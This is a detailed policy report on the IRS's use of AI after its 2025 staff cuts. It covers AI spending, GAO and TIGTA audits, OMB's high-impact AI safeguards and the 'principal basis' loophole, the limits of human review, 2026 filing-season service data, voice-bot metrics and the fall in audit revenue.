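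The IRS could make up for some of the lost data by making better use of its existing audit results, as TIGTA had urged, but old results would help only with familiar kinds of returns, not with those affected by new law. TIGTA found that a high percentage of the audits chosen by the IRS's selection models ended with no change in tax, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes.

AI might also make some audits cheaper. In Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*, Tom O'Saben of the National Association of Tax Professionals says he expects the IRS to use AI to question deductions automatically, without "the personnel, which they don't have". If he is right, the IRS could check more returns with fewer people and have more audit results to learn from. But these checks would probably work much better for simple questions, such as whether a taxpayer can document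 a deduction, than for the complicated returns that revenue agents examine.

### What the IRS spends on AI

The published figures do not show that the IRS cut its AI spending, because they cover different units in different years:

| Fiscal year | Units covered | Estimated AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | IT and RAAS | Over $58 million |
| 2025 | RAAS only | Over $28 million |
| 2026 (planned) | RAAS only | $32 million |

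The IT department did not give GAO new estimates for 2025 or 2026. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* attributes the whole $58 million to RAAS, which would wrongly suggest that the unit halved its spending in a year. (The article also credits the IRS with all 129 of the Treasury's use cases.) The only comparable figures are RAAS's for 2025 and 2026, which show a planned increase of about 14 percent.

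The estimates include contractors, software and hardware but not employees' pay, which the IRS told GAO could add 30 to 50 percent. On that basis, RAAS's AI work would have cost roughly $36 million to $42 million in 2025.

RAAS planned to spend more after losing 63 people, so a lack of money does not seem to have been its main problem. Contractors can replace some of the lost labor, but only if the IRS has enough procurement staff to sign the contracts and enough experts to judge the work.

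### GAO's warning and the missing skills plan

GAO concluded that the staff losses, the IRS's ambitions for AI and the lack of a plan to close its skills gaps together "increase the risk that IRS AI efforts will not succeed". An IT official said his team was pushing many AI tools and expected broad demand for more AI in the 2026 filing season. GAO warned that without enough staff, the IRS could start projects it could not support, or deploy AI without the people to make sure employees use it responsibly.

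The IRS probably had too few people for its AI work, and the people it had probably lacked some of the right skills, but it had not worked out which skills were missing. RAAS officials had discussed the skills gaps informally, but not with the Human Capital Office, which handles workforce planning.

An official in that office said the Treasury and the IRS had to finish their strategic plans first. The Treasury had intended to complete its plan by September 2025, but had not published its strategic goals by December. In a separate audit, of the 2025 filing season, GAO found that the IRS had also put its earlier workforce plans on hold while it wrote a new one. GAO recommended that the IRS update its strategic workforce plan, and the agency neither agreed nor disagreed. The IRS did not need a new strategy to list the skills it had just lost or the existing AI tools it had no staff left to maintain,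 though the delay is understandable for long-term hiring targets.

Hiring replacements was difficult. On top of the hiring freeze, federal agencies could hire no more than one person for every four who left. The IRS had a faster process for hiring data scientists, but could not use it during the freeze. Officials also thought the way the IRS had dismissed people and its requirement to work in the office would make it harder to attract experts. The agency's short-term hiring plan concentrated on customer support and audits. It included some computer engineers, computer scientists and a data scientist, but assigned none of them to AI.

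The remaining option was to train existing staff. The IRS's chief data and analytics officer described several Treasury programs that teach skills such as data literacy, and another official said demand for AI courses had risen. GAO thought training would close only some of the gaps. A short course can teach an auditor to use an AI tool sensibly, but learning to build a fraud model or find out why one has stopped working takes much longer.

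In its first recommendation, GAO called on the IRS to identify the skills it needs for AI and make a plan to fill the gaps. The IRS agreed. According to its February 2026 letter to GAO, RAAS will lead the work, close the gaps through hiring and targeted training, and offer AI training to the whole workforce. The letter gives no deadline and no target for the number of specialists to hire.

Representatives Terri Sewell and Linda Sánchez, the Democrats who had requested the audit, said the administration had hollowed out "the very experts responsible for building and overseeing the tools", The Washington Times reported. The staffing figures support that claim. They also said the cuts had pushed the IRS "even further into the dark ages". That is an exaggeration, since the agency had 49 AI uses in operation in June 2025 and was still adding more.

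### What has happened since March 2026

There is no public sign that the IRS has finished its skills plan. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in spring 2026.

Some of the IRS's staffing decisions in 2026 probably made the gap harder to close. Government Executive reported that the employees the IRS sent to taxpayer services in February included people from IT and human resources. These departments run many of the AI tools and plan the workforce. The year's new hires would help the IRS's AI work only if some had the right skills.

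Even so, the IRS kept expanding its use of AI. Its chief executive was promoting an "AI-first IRS" by October, and the agency was testing a new agentic tool for fraud cases in November. This is evidence against the bleakest reading of GAO's warning, that the IRS would be unable to take on new AI projects. Ready-made tools may explain part of the growth, because an agency can adopt them without many in-house specialists.

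GAO had also warned about oversight, and in September 2026 Cohn reported that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses.

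## What safeguards apply when an IRS tool affects a taxpayer?

The strictest federal safeguards apply only to AI that an agency has labeled high-impact. The IRS must test such a tool before using it, assess its effects on taxpayers, have an independent reviewer check that assessment, and offer a way to appeal. Other tools fall under the IRS's general rules on privacy, security and generative AI. A taxpayer's protection depends on how the IRS applies the label and whether it carries out the required checks.

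### What the high-impact label requires

OMB set seven minimum practices for high-impact AI in M-25-21, its April 2025 memorandum. For a model that picks tax returns for audit, they would mean roughly this:

| Practice | What the IRS would have to do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the model against outcomes it expects in real use, and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Describe in writing the model's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on taxpayers |
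| Monitoring | Keep checking the model's performance, for example after a change in tax law |
| Operator training | Teach employees what the scores mean and how to act on them |
| Human oversight | Make people accountable for the model's use and, where practicable, add a fail-safe against serious harm |
| Appeals | Give affected taxpayers a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
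| Feedback | Let employees and the public comment on the model, where appropriate |

The impact assessment involves the most work. The agency must compare the tool's expected benefits with the existing process, explain why the data suit the purpose, and consider privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It must also set a schedule for repeating the assessment. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the tool then looks for gaps. OMB requires only that the official who signs to accept the risk receive the reviewer's comments, and it gives the reviewer no power to block the tool.

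Many of the IRS's tools come from outside companies, which may not share their code or data. The IRS must then test the tool without that information, for instance by sending it queries and checking the answers.

Some of the practices are stricter than others. Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that agencies are strictly required to test a tool before use, but have to take public feedback only "where appropriate". OMB qualifies the right to appeal in a similar way, and lets an agency rely on an existing appeals process. The IRS has one for audit results, so it may not need a new one for its audit-selection models, even though winning an appeal doesn't spare a taxpayer the audit itself.

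### Deadlines, waivers and pilots

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that their high-impact tools followed all seven practices. If a tool does not comply, the agency must safely stop using it.

The Biden administration had set a similar rule. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which M-25-21 replaced, required agencies to comply by December 1, 2024 or stop using the AI until they did. M-25-21 in effect gave agencies that had missed that date another 16 months.

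Stopping the use of a tool can also cause harm. If the IRS had switched off a noncompliant fraud filter on April 3, less than two weeks before the main deadline for filing tax returns, it might have paid refunds to identity thieves.

An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of the practices for a tool if following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law and government policy allow.

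Under the IRS policy of February 2026, the Treasury's chief AI officer, not the IRS, decides whether to grant a waiver. The official responsible for the tool drafts the request, and a team of experts and then a governance board examine it before the chief AI officer decides.

Pilots can proceed without all seven practices if they are small and short. OMB requires the chief AI officer to certify each pilot, and the people affected should be able to opt out where possible. The IRS has its chief data and analytics officer certify its pilots, and the governance board makes the final decision. This exemption could cover a trial such as the agentic tool for fraud cases, if the IRS considers that tool high-impact. Opting out would be hard to arrange in that trial because people committing fraud would probably ask to do so.

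### When is AI "a principal basis" for a decision?

The high-impact label depends on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects on rights or safety. OMB wrote "a", not "the", so a decision can have more than one principal basis. OMB also states that a tool can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the label just by adding an employee to the process.

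The hard case for the IRS is a risk score that an employee reviews before deciding whether to open an audit. In the invented example of the touring musician, the score put the return among the top 200, but an employee saw that the travel costs were normal and decided not to audit.

An official could argue that the score was not a principal basis, because the employee read the return, had information the model lacked, and rejected its recommendation. But the employee looked at the musician's return only because of its score. No employee looked at returns far down the ranking, so their outcome depended on the score alone.

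One way to test the official's argument is to count how often employees reject the returns the model ranks highest. If they open audits on 195 of the top 200, the score determines nearly all of the selections, but their own judgment matters much more if they reject 100. Even then, the score has determined whose returns they consider, so the better reading is that it is "a principal basis" in both cases. The wording is loose enough, though, for an official to argue that it isn't when employees reject half the returns.

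OMB lists 15 categories of AI that it presumes to be high-impact, and tax audits are not among them. The IRS added a sixteenth in its February 2026 policy, for AI that "informs or influences whether a taxpayer will be subject to audit" or which parts of a return the agency will examine. A reviewed risk score clearly fits that description.

But other parts of the same policy weaken this protection. The official responsible for a tool in any of the 16 categories must still make the final decision on whether it is high-impact, using OMB's definition. The glossary adds that AI can be part of a process in one of these categories without being high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. An audit-selection model is therefore presumed to be high-impact, but an official can argue that it isn't.

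The same test has clearer results for some other IRS tools. The last column below is based on OMB's wording, not on the IRS's own decisions.

| Tool | Closest presumed category | Is the AI's output a principal basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a refund over possible identity theft | Detecting fraudulent use of government services | Yes, because the refund stops before an employee looks at it |
| ID.me identity check | Controlling access to online services for benefits | Probably, if failing the check keeps someone out |
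| Translating tax documents | Translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision | Depends on the document |
| Chatbot that gives general tax information | None | Probably not |

### The dispute over the test

Across the government, agencies labeled about 12 percent of their AI uses in 2025, or roughly 430, as high-impact. They reported another 110 uses that fell into categories presumed to be high-impact but decided that these were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies justified these exclusions by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. "To me, that's extremely narrow as a definition," she said.

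Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, helped write the Biden administration's AI policies. She told FedScoop that the phrase could confuse some officials and give a loophole to others who do not want the rules to cover their systems. She also objected on technical grounds that high-impact AI usually informs a person, who then acts, and it "can be really hard to tell" how much the AI contributed. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer.

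Friedler has an obvious stake in the older rules, but she has not dismissed the newer ones. In a 2025 article, she and Andrew Selbst, a law professor, wrote that the two memorandums cover largely the same AI and that the continuity between them is more striking than the changes. Her later criticism came after agencies published their 2025 inventories, which showed how they were using the exemption.

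FedScoop reports that some agencies, which it does not name, also removed high-impact labels around the April 2026 deadline. Agencies have a strong incentive to decide that a tool is not high-impact, because otherwise they must comply or switch it off. A few of these changes may still have been honest corrections.

OMB's reasons for the rule are mostly about cost and delay. It wants agencies to face only the requirements needed for responsible use, and to match their precautions to the risk. In a White House (2025) announcement of the policy, federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing processes for the government's slow adoption of AI. OMB does not explain why it chose "principal basis", but a narrow test exempts minor tools from the paperwork.

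Friedler's alternative would cover many tools if an agency applied it to every decision. Software that transcribes a taxpayer's phone call is part of the process if an auditor later reads the transcript, and so is software that reads a scanned form. An AI governance team that had lost three-quarters of its staff could not fully review all of these tools, and might end up reviewing none of them carefully.

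OMB's position also has a weakness, because OMB recognizes in its memorandum that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, or when people don't realize how much it influenced them. The IRS's sixteenth category is a sensible compromise because it applies something close to Friedler's test, but only to audits, where a mistake can take a lot of a taxpayer's time and money. It would work better if officials could not use the "principal basis" wording to get around it.

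### How the IRS changed its own rules

In March 2025, the IRS suspended the central reviews under its 2024 policy, GAO reported. It issued an interim policy around the same time, while its AI governance team was losing most of its staff. OMB did not replace the Biden-era memorandum until April 3, so the old federal requirements were still formally in force when the reviews stopped.

The permanent policy took effect on February 10, 2026, 52 days before OMB's deadline. It restored expert review, but only for high-impact uses:

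1. A manager or executive in the unit responsible for the tool decides whether it is high-impact.
2. If it is, the project team carries out the seven practices.
3. The AI Assurance Team, whose members include lawyers and specialists in privacy, security and data, checks the work and records the result in the internal inventory.
4. The manager or executive accepts the remaining risk and approves the tool for use.

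For any other tool, the manager's or executive's approval is enough. This is a reasonable way to use a small number of experts, as long as the first step is done correctly. If an official decides that a tool in a presumed category is not high-impact, the assurance team reviews that decision and the governance board makes the final one. But the policy requires no such review when an official fails to recognize that a tool belongs in one of the categories. An expert might spot the mistake in the inventory, if the tool is listed there.

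The assurance team's independence is also limited. The team includes people from RAAS, which builds many of the IRS's models. RAAS reports to the chief data and analytics officer, who also oversees compliance with the AI rules. Data scientists are useful on the team because they know where models go wrong, but under OMB's rule they should not review tools they helped develop.

All of the IRS's AI systems must keep a record of who has accessed taxpayer information. Employees may not enter that information into public chatbots, and must check what a generative tool produces before using it in their work. They may not use generative AI to make binding decisions about taxpayers' rights without proper oversight. Employees can lose their jobs for breaking the rules on generative AI.

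### What the Treasury promised

According to the Treasury's September 2025 compliance plan, the department protects its AI with risk assessments, controlled testing, continuous monitoring for bias and security threats, and independent compliance reviews. A department-wide AI Governance Board reviews and can change the bureaus' decisions about which tools are high-impact. If a tool breaks the rules, the Treasury suspends access, halts operations, secures the data and starts to fix the problem.

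At the IRS, the Treasury's largest user of AI, much of this was not in place. The central reviews had been suspended for six months, and the policy that restored expert review would not come for another five. The IRS was also still finding tools missing from its inventory, so the Treasury's board could not have checked how the IRS had classified them. The Treasury's compliance plan used the present tense, as if the safeguards were already working, although such a plan is partly a statement of intentions and other bureaus may have done better.

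The Treasury also wrote that it "does not anticipate the need" for waivers. Without a waiver, the IRS had to bring every deployed high-impact tool into compliance by April 3, 2026, or stop using it.

### What TIGTA found in September 2026

TIGTA published its audit of the IRS's AI risk management on September 28, 2026, nearly six months after the deadline. Cohn's report of hundreds of IRS AI uses, some with no risk assessment, was based on this audit. OMB requires an assessment only for high-impact AI, so a missing one doesn't necessarily break its rules. For example, the IRS could properly skip the assessment for a tool that summarizes meetings.

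More seriously, four of the five high-impact uses in Bracken's account lacked data-testing records. TIGTA had interviewed program managers and data scientists and looked at the documents. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem was across the IRS, but four failures out of five is a poor result because OMB requires every impact assessment to cover data quality.

The managers at RAAS said staff did the checks, but an independent reviewer cannot verify a test that nobody recorded. The IRS also loses the knowledge when the person who ran the test leaves, which is a bigger problem after a year in which many of its AI specialists left. The managers accepted that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk.

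TIGTA recommended standard procedures for data and compliance with OMB's requirements for high-impact AI. The IRS agreed and said it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact tools as of November 2026.

That promise suggests that the IRS was using some high-impact tools in September without having completed the assessments due by April. Under M-25-21, it should have stopped using them or obtained waivers, but Bracken mentions neither. The IRS may have mostly finished the assessments by then, in which case the practical risk was smaller.

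The wording of the IRS's policy may have made it easier to keep using these tools. OMB tells agencies to discontinue a tool that does not follow the minimum practices. The IRS, in its section on ending noncompliant AI, tells officials to plan for a shutdown when a tool "is not performing at an appropriate level". An official could read this as permission to keep using a tool that seems to work well despite missing paperwork, although OMB's stricter rule still applies.

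The extra questions about high-impact uses in the next public inventory should give a better idea of whether the IRS kept its promise.

### What human review can and cannot catch

The National Taxpayers Union Foundation wants a simpler safeguard. It wants a person to review any AI decision that can lead to taxes, penalties, fines or legal action before the IRS takes enforcement action. The foundation distinguishes AI that assists an employee from AI that completes an action alone, and argues that AI must never become "an unreviewable source of enforceable government action". It also wants staff training, strong oversight and a way to appeal.

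NTU's proposal is stricter than OMB's rule, which requires "suitable" human oversight of high-impact AI but does not require someone to approve each action in advance. The proposal would also avoid the argument about "principal basis", because the safeguard would depend on what the IRS does to the taxpayer rather than on how much the AI contributed.

Deciding what counts as enforcement is difficult. When the IRS's software pauses a refund over possible identity theft, an employee reviews the case afterward. If the review had to come first, the IRS could pay a thief before anyone had looked at the return, and stolen money is hard to recover. Honest taxpayers would be better off with a short limit on how long the IRS can hold a refund before someone examines it. NTU's rule makes sense for penalties and tax bills, where a short delay does much less harm.

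A reviewer is good at catching mistakes that are visible in a single case, such as the musician's. The reviewer might also notice that software misread a digit on a scanned form, or that a deduction the model flagged as suspicious was legal.

Many errors do not show up until the audit because an employee reviewing a return usually cannot see the receipts behind it. Don't Mess With Taxes described many no-change audits. If employees reviewed those returns beforehand, their reviews did not prevent the wasted work. Reviewers may also trust the score too much, especially when they have many cases and little time.

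A reviewer also sees only the returns that the model selects, and so cannot catch the ones it misses. Nor can someone who looks at one return at a time easily tell whether the model treats groups of taxpayers differently. Suppose that two groups each file 1,000 returns, and that 100 returns in each group contain errors:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the model selects | 80 | 40 |
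| Selected returns with errors | 40 | 20 |
| Correct returns selected | 40 of 900 | 20 of 900 |

In each group, half of the selected returns contain errors, so the model looks equally accurate for both groups to the people reviewing its choices. Yet an honest taxpayer in group A is twice as likely to be audited as one in group B. The IRS could discover this only by comparing how often the model selects each group with how often each group makes mistakes. It would need to audit some returns at random to learn each group's error rate.

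OMB requires monitoring as well as human oversight. According to Law360's *IRS Urged To Use Past Audits To Refine AI Tax Models*, TIGTA wants the IRS to make more use of past audit results, which would also help with monitoring. OMB still tells agencies to watch for civil rights violations, but Friedler and Selbst identify the lower priority of bias and equity as one of the two biggest changes in the 2025 memorandum. The IRS may therefore face less pressure to look for differences between groups, which a reviewer working through individual cases is unlikely to find.

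## What happened to taxpayer service and tax collection after the cuts?

In 2026 most taxpayers filed their returns and got their refunds without trouble, but people who needed help from an IRS employee found it harder to get. Audits had already brought in much less money in fiscal 2025. The IRS did not measure how its AI tools affected taxpayer service or audit revenue.

### The 2026 filing season

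In January 2026, Newsday reported a warning from the National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, that the season would probably be hard for taxpayers who ran into problems. She concluded in June that the IRS had done better than expected in most respects. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) compares the season with the previous one:

| January to mid-April | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
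|---|---|---|---|
| Individual returns received | 140.6 million | 140.2 million | −0.3% |
| Individual returns processed | 138.1 million | 138.6 million | +0.4% |
| Refunds issued | 86.0 million | 90.4 million | +5% |
| Average refund | $2,942 | $3,275 | +11% |
| Calls answered by employees | 12.4 million | 9.9 million | −20% |
| Average time on hold | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | +81% (from unrounded figures) |
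| Returns and cases awaiting manual work | 9.0 million | 10.5 million | +17% |
| Fully staffed walk-in centers | 102 | 42 | −59% |

About 98 percent of individual returns arrived electronically, and about 98 percent of refunds went out by direct deposit, so software handled most returns from start to finish. Collins considered the IRS's progress with its IT systems the main reason for the season's success. The agency had also updated its systems in time to reflect more than 100 changes to the tax code. Most of this is conventional automation that does not need AI.

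#### When a return got stuck

The IRS suspended more than 14 million individual returns during processing, but most were not delayed for long. About 1.1 million taxpayers waited longer than the normal processing time for their refunds, about five and a half weeks on average.

The identity theft filters, which use machine learning, flagged 2.6 million returns, up from 2.3 million in 2025. By April 18 the IRS had released about 1.2 million of these refunds, so at least 44 percent of the flagged returns seem to have been legitimate. It had confirmed identity theft in 59,000 cases, and most of the rest were still unresolved. The IRS got better at clearing returns by itself, releasing 269,000 refunds after checking its own records, compared with 24,000 the year before.

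Other taxpayers had to prove their identity. An automated filter can hold a refund in seconds, and an honest taxpayer may need an employee to get it released. Many taxpayers tried to verify their identity by phone, but employees answered only 19 percent of the 2.4 million calls to the line for this purpose.

Victims of identity theft waited much longer. More than 500,000 had open cases, which took an average of 600 days to resolve. That was down slightly from 630 days in fiscal 2025 and 676 in fiscal 2024, so not every service got worse after the cuts.

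Some delays had little to do with staffing. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop issuing paper checks where practicable, and the IRS wrote to taxpayers who had not given valid bank details. Those who did not reply generally waited about six weeks for a check, whereas in 2025 most paper checks had gone out within about a week.

#### Phones and walk-in centers

The drop in answered calls was partly deliberate. The employees who answer the IRS's main phone lines also process letters and account cases, and they can't easily switch between the two. To answer nearly every call at busy times, the agency has to keep employees waiting for calls at quiet times. Collins had recommended accepting lower phone service so that employees could do more paperwork, and the IRS cut its 2026 goal for these lines from 85 to 70 percent.

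The unit scored 73 percent, down from 87 percent, on a measure that counts only callers who get past the recorded prompts and wait for an employee. Idle time on the phones fell from more than a million hours to about 333,000, though some of that decrease probably came from having fewer employees. The unit's backlog of correspondence fell from 3.4 million items to 2.9 million, and 63 percent of the backlog was overdue, compared with 67 percent a year earlier.

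The policy does not explain the poor service on other lines. People who could not pay their full tax bill made 3.4 million calls to the installment plan line. Employees answered 31 percent of these calls, after an average wait of 45 minutes. Poor service on this line also affects tax collection, because many callers were trying to arrange payment. Taxpayers can also set up plans online, but they created only about 151,000 that way through March.

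Employees at the walk-in centers provided 38 percent fewer hours of help but completed about 325,000 scheduled appointments, up from 302,000. The National Taxpayer Advocate does not report whether the people who came to them got their problems solved.

### The Zero Paper Initiative

Under the Zero Paper Initiative, which began in April 2025, outside vendors scan paper returns, extract the data and load it into the system that processes electronic returns. FedScoop reported that by January 2026, most paper returns had gone back to employees for manual processing because of problems with vendors. Collins called the goal of mostly paperless processing "unattainable" for 2026.

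The results in the filing season were better than that suggests, especially for employers' returns:

| Share of paper returns that vendors digitized | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Employment tax returns (Forms 940 and 941) | 11.4% | 93.6% |
| Individual income tax returns (Form 1040) | Less than 1% | 27.6% |

The jump for employment tax returns probably did not save much typing, because machines were already reading about 96 percent of these forms in 2025. That year, the IRS processed 85 percent of them with an older scanning system, which it almost stopped using in 2026. The change did put the data into a more modern system.

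The gain for individual returns was real because the older system had not handled them in either year. Vendors digitized 785,000 of these returns, and employees typed in the rest. Only one of the four vendors had passed the IRS's accuracy tests for Form 1040, which limited how many returns the IRS could send to vendors.

The combined accuracy rate for scanned returns fell from 92 percent in 2024 to 87 percent in 2025 and 85 percent in 2026.

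Digitizing a return can also move work to a later stage. An employee who processes a paper return by hand can fix some problems early, but the vendors cannot, so another employee has to deal with them later. The number of suspended returns rose from 3.4 million to 5.4 million, which more than offset a small drop in paper returns waiting for processing.

The National Taxpayer Advocate suggests the initiative may have contributed to this increase. That is plausible, but the suspended returns also include electronic ones and possible identity theft cases, and the new tax law may have led people to make more mistakes. The 785,000 digitized individual returns would account for less than half of the 2 million increase even if the IRS had suspended all of them.

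These results are not a test of the AI tool for routing scanned mail, which was still in pre-deployment in January.

### What 25 million bot sessions mean

The jump in bot sessions that the IRS reported to GAO, from over 5 million in the 2024 filing season to nearly 25 million in 2025, came before most of the departing employees had stopped working. In 2026, after they had left, voice-bot volume rose only 4 percent, from 26.6 million to 27.6 million. (The National Taxpayer Advocate's figure for 2025 is higher than GAO's even though it leaves out chatbots, so the two probably use different dates or counting rules.)

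The number of sessions is a poor measure of how many problems the bots solved. If a taxpayer asks a voice bot about a missing refund two days in a row, doesn't understand the replies, and calls on the third day to ask for an employee, the IRS could count three sessions even though the bot hasn't solved her problem. The count can also rise because the IRS sends more callers to a bot before they can reach a person.

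The 2026 figures include some information about how the calls ended. The shares below come from the IRS, and the numbers of calls are those shares multiplied by the total of 27.6 million.

| How the call to the voice bot ended | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The bot completed it | 17% | 4.7 million |
| The caller transferred to an employee | 46% | 12.7 million |
| The caller disconnected | 14% | 3.9 million |
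| Other or unknown | 23% | 6.3 million |

IRS employees answered 9.9 million calls in total, so if each transfer was a separate call, at least 2.8 million of the transferred calls never reached an employee.

Completed calls are a better measure than sessions, but an imperfect one. A bot can complete a call by giving a wrong answer that the taxpayer believes, and a caller who disconnects may have heard what she needed. The IRS could learn more by checking how many people call again about the same problem within a few weeks.

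It is also unclear whether the bots made up for the 2.5 million fewer calls that employees answered, because the bots' completion rate for 2025 is missing. If that rate was 17 percent, as in 2026, the bots completed only about 170,000 more calls in 2026. To offset the whole drop, the rate would have had to double from about 8 percent in 2025 to 17 percent in 2026. Taxpayers also made about 2 million fewer calls in 2026, so the IRS did not need to replace every call its employees no longer answered.

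AI may help in ways that the bot statistics don't measure. About 12,000 customer service representatives can use "Archie", an AI tool that searches the IRS's staff manual. If Archie helps them find the right rule faster, they can take more calls.

### Why audits brought in less money

IRS audits brought in about $10 billion in fiscal 2024 and $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, a drop of 35 percent, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026). The numbers come from a TIGTA review that Don't Mess With Taxes identifies as *Trends in Compliance Activities Through Fiscal Year 2025*. TIGTA compared several years of IRS statistics on staffing, audits and revenue. This comparison can show that staffing and revenue fell together, but not how much of the lost revenue was due to the cuts.

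| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year-end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Audit revenue | About $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Additional tax proposed after audits | $31.9 billion | $29.0 billion | $26.8 billion |

The 2023 revenue figure is calculated from the 41 percent increase the following year, reported in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. The figures for proposed tax come from Taxgirl (2026).

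The evidence that the staff cuts caused a decline is strongest for new audits. The IRS started 30 percent fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025, and 27 percent fewer of people with incomes above $400,000. The division for small businesses and self-employed people paused new audits from March through September 2025 because it was unsure what resources it would have. TIGTA said the staff reductions contributed to the drop in individual audits.

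The link to that year's revenue is less certain. Audits often take years to bring in money, so many of the audits the IRS did not start in 2025 would have raised revenue only in later years. Staff who left during an audit could have reduced revenue sooner, because the IRS had to reassign the case or drop it.

Audit revenue may also have been unusually high in fiscal 2024. In 2025 it was only about 8 percent lower than in 2023. The additional tax that auditors proposed had already fallen in 2024, while the IRS was still hiring, and it fell by only a further 8 percent in 2025. The cuts probably reduced audit revenue, but TIGTA's figures are not enough to attribute the whole $3.5 billion drop to them.

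TIGTA warned that the consequences of the cuts "are likely to become more apparent over time". It made no recommendations to the IRS, and the Journal of Accountancy reports no response from the agency.

#### Record tax revenue

The government still collected a record $5.3 trillion in taxes in fiscal 2025, not adjusted for inflation (Bramwell, 2026, *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*). Total revenue is a poor measure of enforcement because most people pay without an audit. The lost $3.5 billion is less than 0.1% of the total.

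It is also small next to the estimated $696 billion in taxes that go unpaid each year, a figure reported in WNYC's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?*. But about 77 percent of this comes from people and businesses understating what they owe, and audits are one of the IRS's main ways of finding it. Audits may also make other taxpayers more careful, an effect the revenue figures do not include.

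Audits bring in only a small part of enforcement revenue; collection activities brought in 84 percent of it between fiscal 2023 and 2025, according to Taxgirl. Collection revenue grew 17 percent over that period, largely because the IRS restarted automated notices that it had paused at times during the pandemic. These notices are an older kind of automation than the AI that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised would enhance collections.

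Total enforcement revenue fell from $98.7 billion in fiscal 2024 to $93.8 billion in fiscal 2025. A decline in audit revenue accounted for about 70 percent of the drop. Revenue from other enforcement fell by less than 2 percent.

#### Figures for fiscal 2026

Fiscal 2025 ended on September 30, 2025, four months before the Treasury published its January 2026 inventory, so the audit figures can't be used to judge tools that the IRS had not yet deployed by then. The IRS was already using some AI that year, including 18 tools for tax compliance and fraud detection in operation by June 2025. Those tools may have prevented a larger drop or made no difference.

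An early figure for fiscal 2026 is more encouraging. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue had risen 12 percent in the first five months of the year, October 2025 to February 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Most of the departing employees had left before this period.

The increase does not necessarily mean that audits had recovered. Most enforcement revenue comes from unpaid balances, so collections could raise the total while audit revenue kept falling. A few large payments can also distort a five-month total. TIGTA published its fiscal 2025 figures 11 months after the year ended. If it keeps to that schedule, comparable figures for fiscal 2026 will appear around August 2027.

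### Why nobody can isolate the effect of AI

The IRS tracked the technical performance of its AI tools but, as GAO found, not how much each one contributed to the agency's goals. The two kinds of measure can give very different impressions, as these examples show:

| Tool | Technical measure | Measure of results |
|---|---|---|
| Voice bot | Share of words it recognizes correctly | Share of callers who do not need to call again |
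| Form-reading software | Share of boxes it reads correctly | Staff hours saved, after correcting its mistakes |
| Audit-selection model | How well it predicts past audit results | Extra tax collected per hour of auditors' work |

A voice bot could recognize every word and still leave most callers without an answer.

The IRS also did not ask teams which of its strategic goals their tools supported. AI governance officials thought it was enough to place each tool in one of the inventory's three broad categories. They also said that AI may be only a small part of a larger project, which makes its contribution hard to identify. That is a fair reason not to demand an exact dollar figure for every tool, but the IRS could still count repeat calls or hours of typing.

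GAO addressed these gaps in its last two recommendations. It asked the IRS to require teams to report how each AI tool fits the agency's strategic goals (recommendation 7), and to set performance measures and report results that it could use when deciding which AI to invest in (recommendation 8). OMB already requires agencies to assess the effects of high-impact AI, but GAO wanted the IRS to assess its other tools too. The IRS agreed with both recommendations. Officials had said they were considering adding a field for strategic goals to the inventory, but needed the Treasury and the IRS to settle those goals first.

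#### A comparison that could work

Better measures alone would not show what caused any change in call length between the 2025 and 2026 filing seasons. Over that time, the IRS lost staff, lowered its phone goal, reassigned employees and began applying a new tax law, and any of these could have been the cause.

The IRS could separate the effect of a tool by introducing it in some offices before others. Suppose it has 40 similar call-center teams and wants to test an AI tool that searches the staff manual. It chooses 20 teams at random to get the tool in January, and the other 20 get it in May. It then compares how many cases each group resolves per hour. The numbers here are invented:

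| | Before the test | During the test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with the tool | 4.0 | 4.6 | +0.6 |
| Teams without it | 4.1 | 4.3 | +0.2 |

Teams with the tool improved by 0.6 cases per hour, but teams without it also improved, perhaps because new employees had gained experience. Subtracting the second group's improvement leaves 0.4 cases per hour as the estimated effect of the tool.

Without random selection, managers might give the tool to their best teams, which could improve faster anyway. The IRS would also have to count a case as resolved only if the taxpayer did not call back about it. Otherwise, a tool that gave quick wrong answers would look like a success.

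As of May 2026, the IRS had given new call-management tools to only about 500 representatives and was still extending them to others. Choosing at random who gets them next would cost little and require little change to how the IRS introduces software, but the agency would need enough analysts to compare representatives who have the tools with those who don't.

The IRS could test an audit-selection model by having some teams choose returns with it and similar teams choose without it, then comparing how many audits lead to a change in tax and how much money they bring in. This would take longer than testing a phone tool, which might show results within one filing season, because the full revenue from the audits could take years to arrive.
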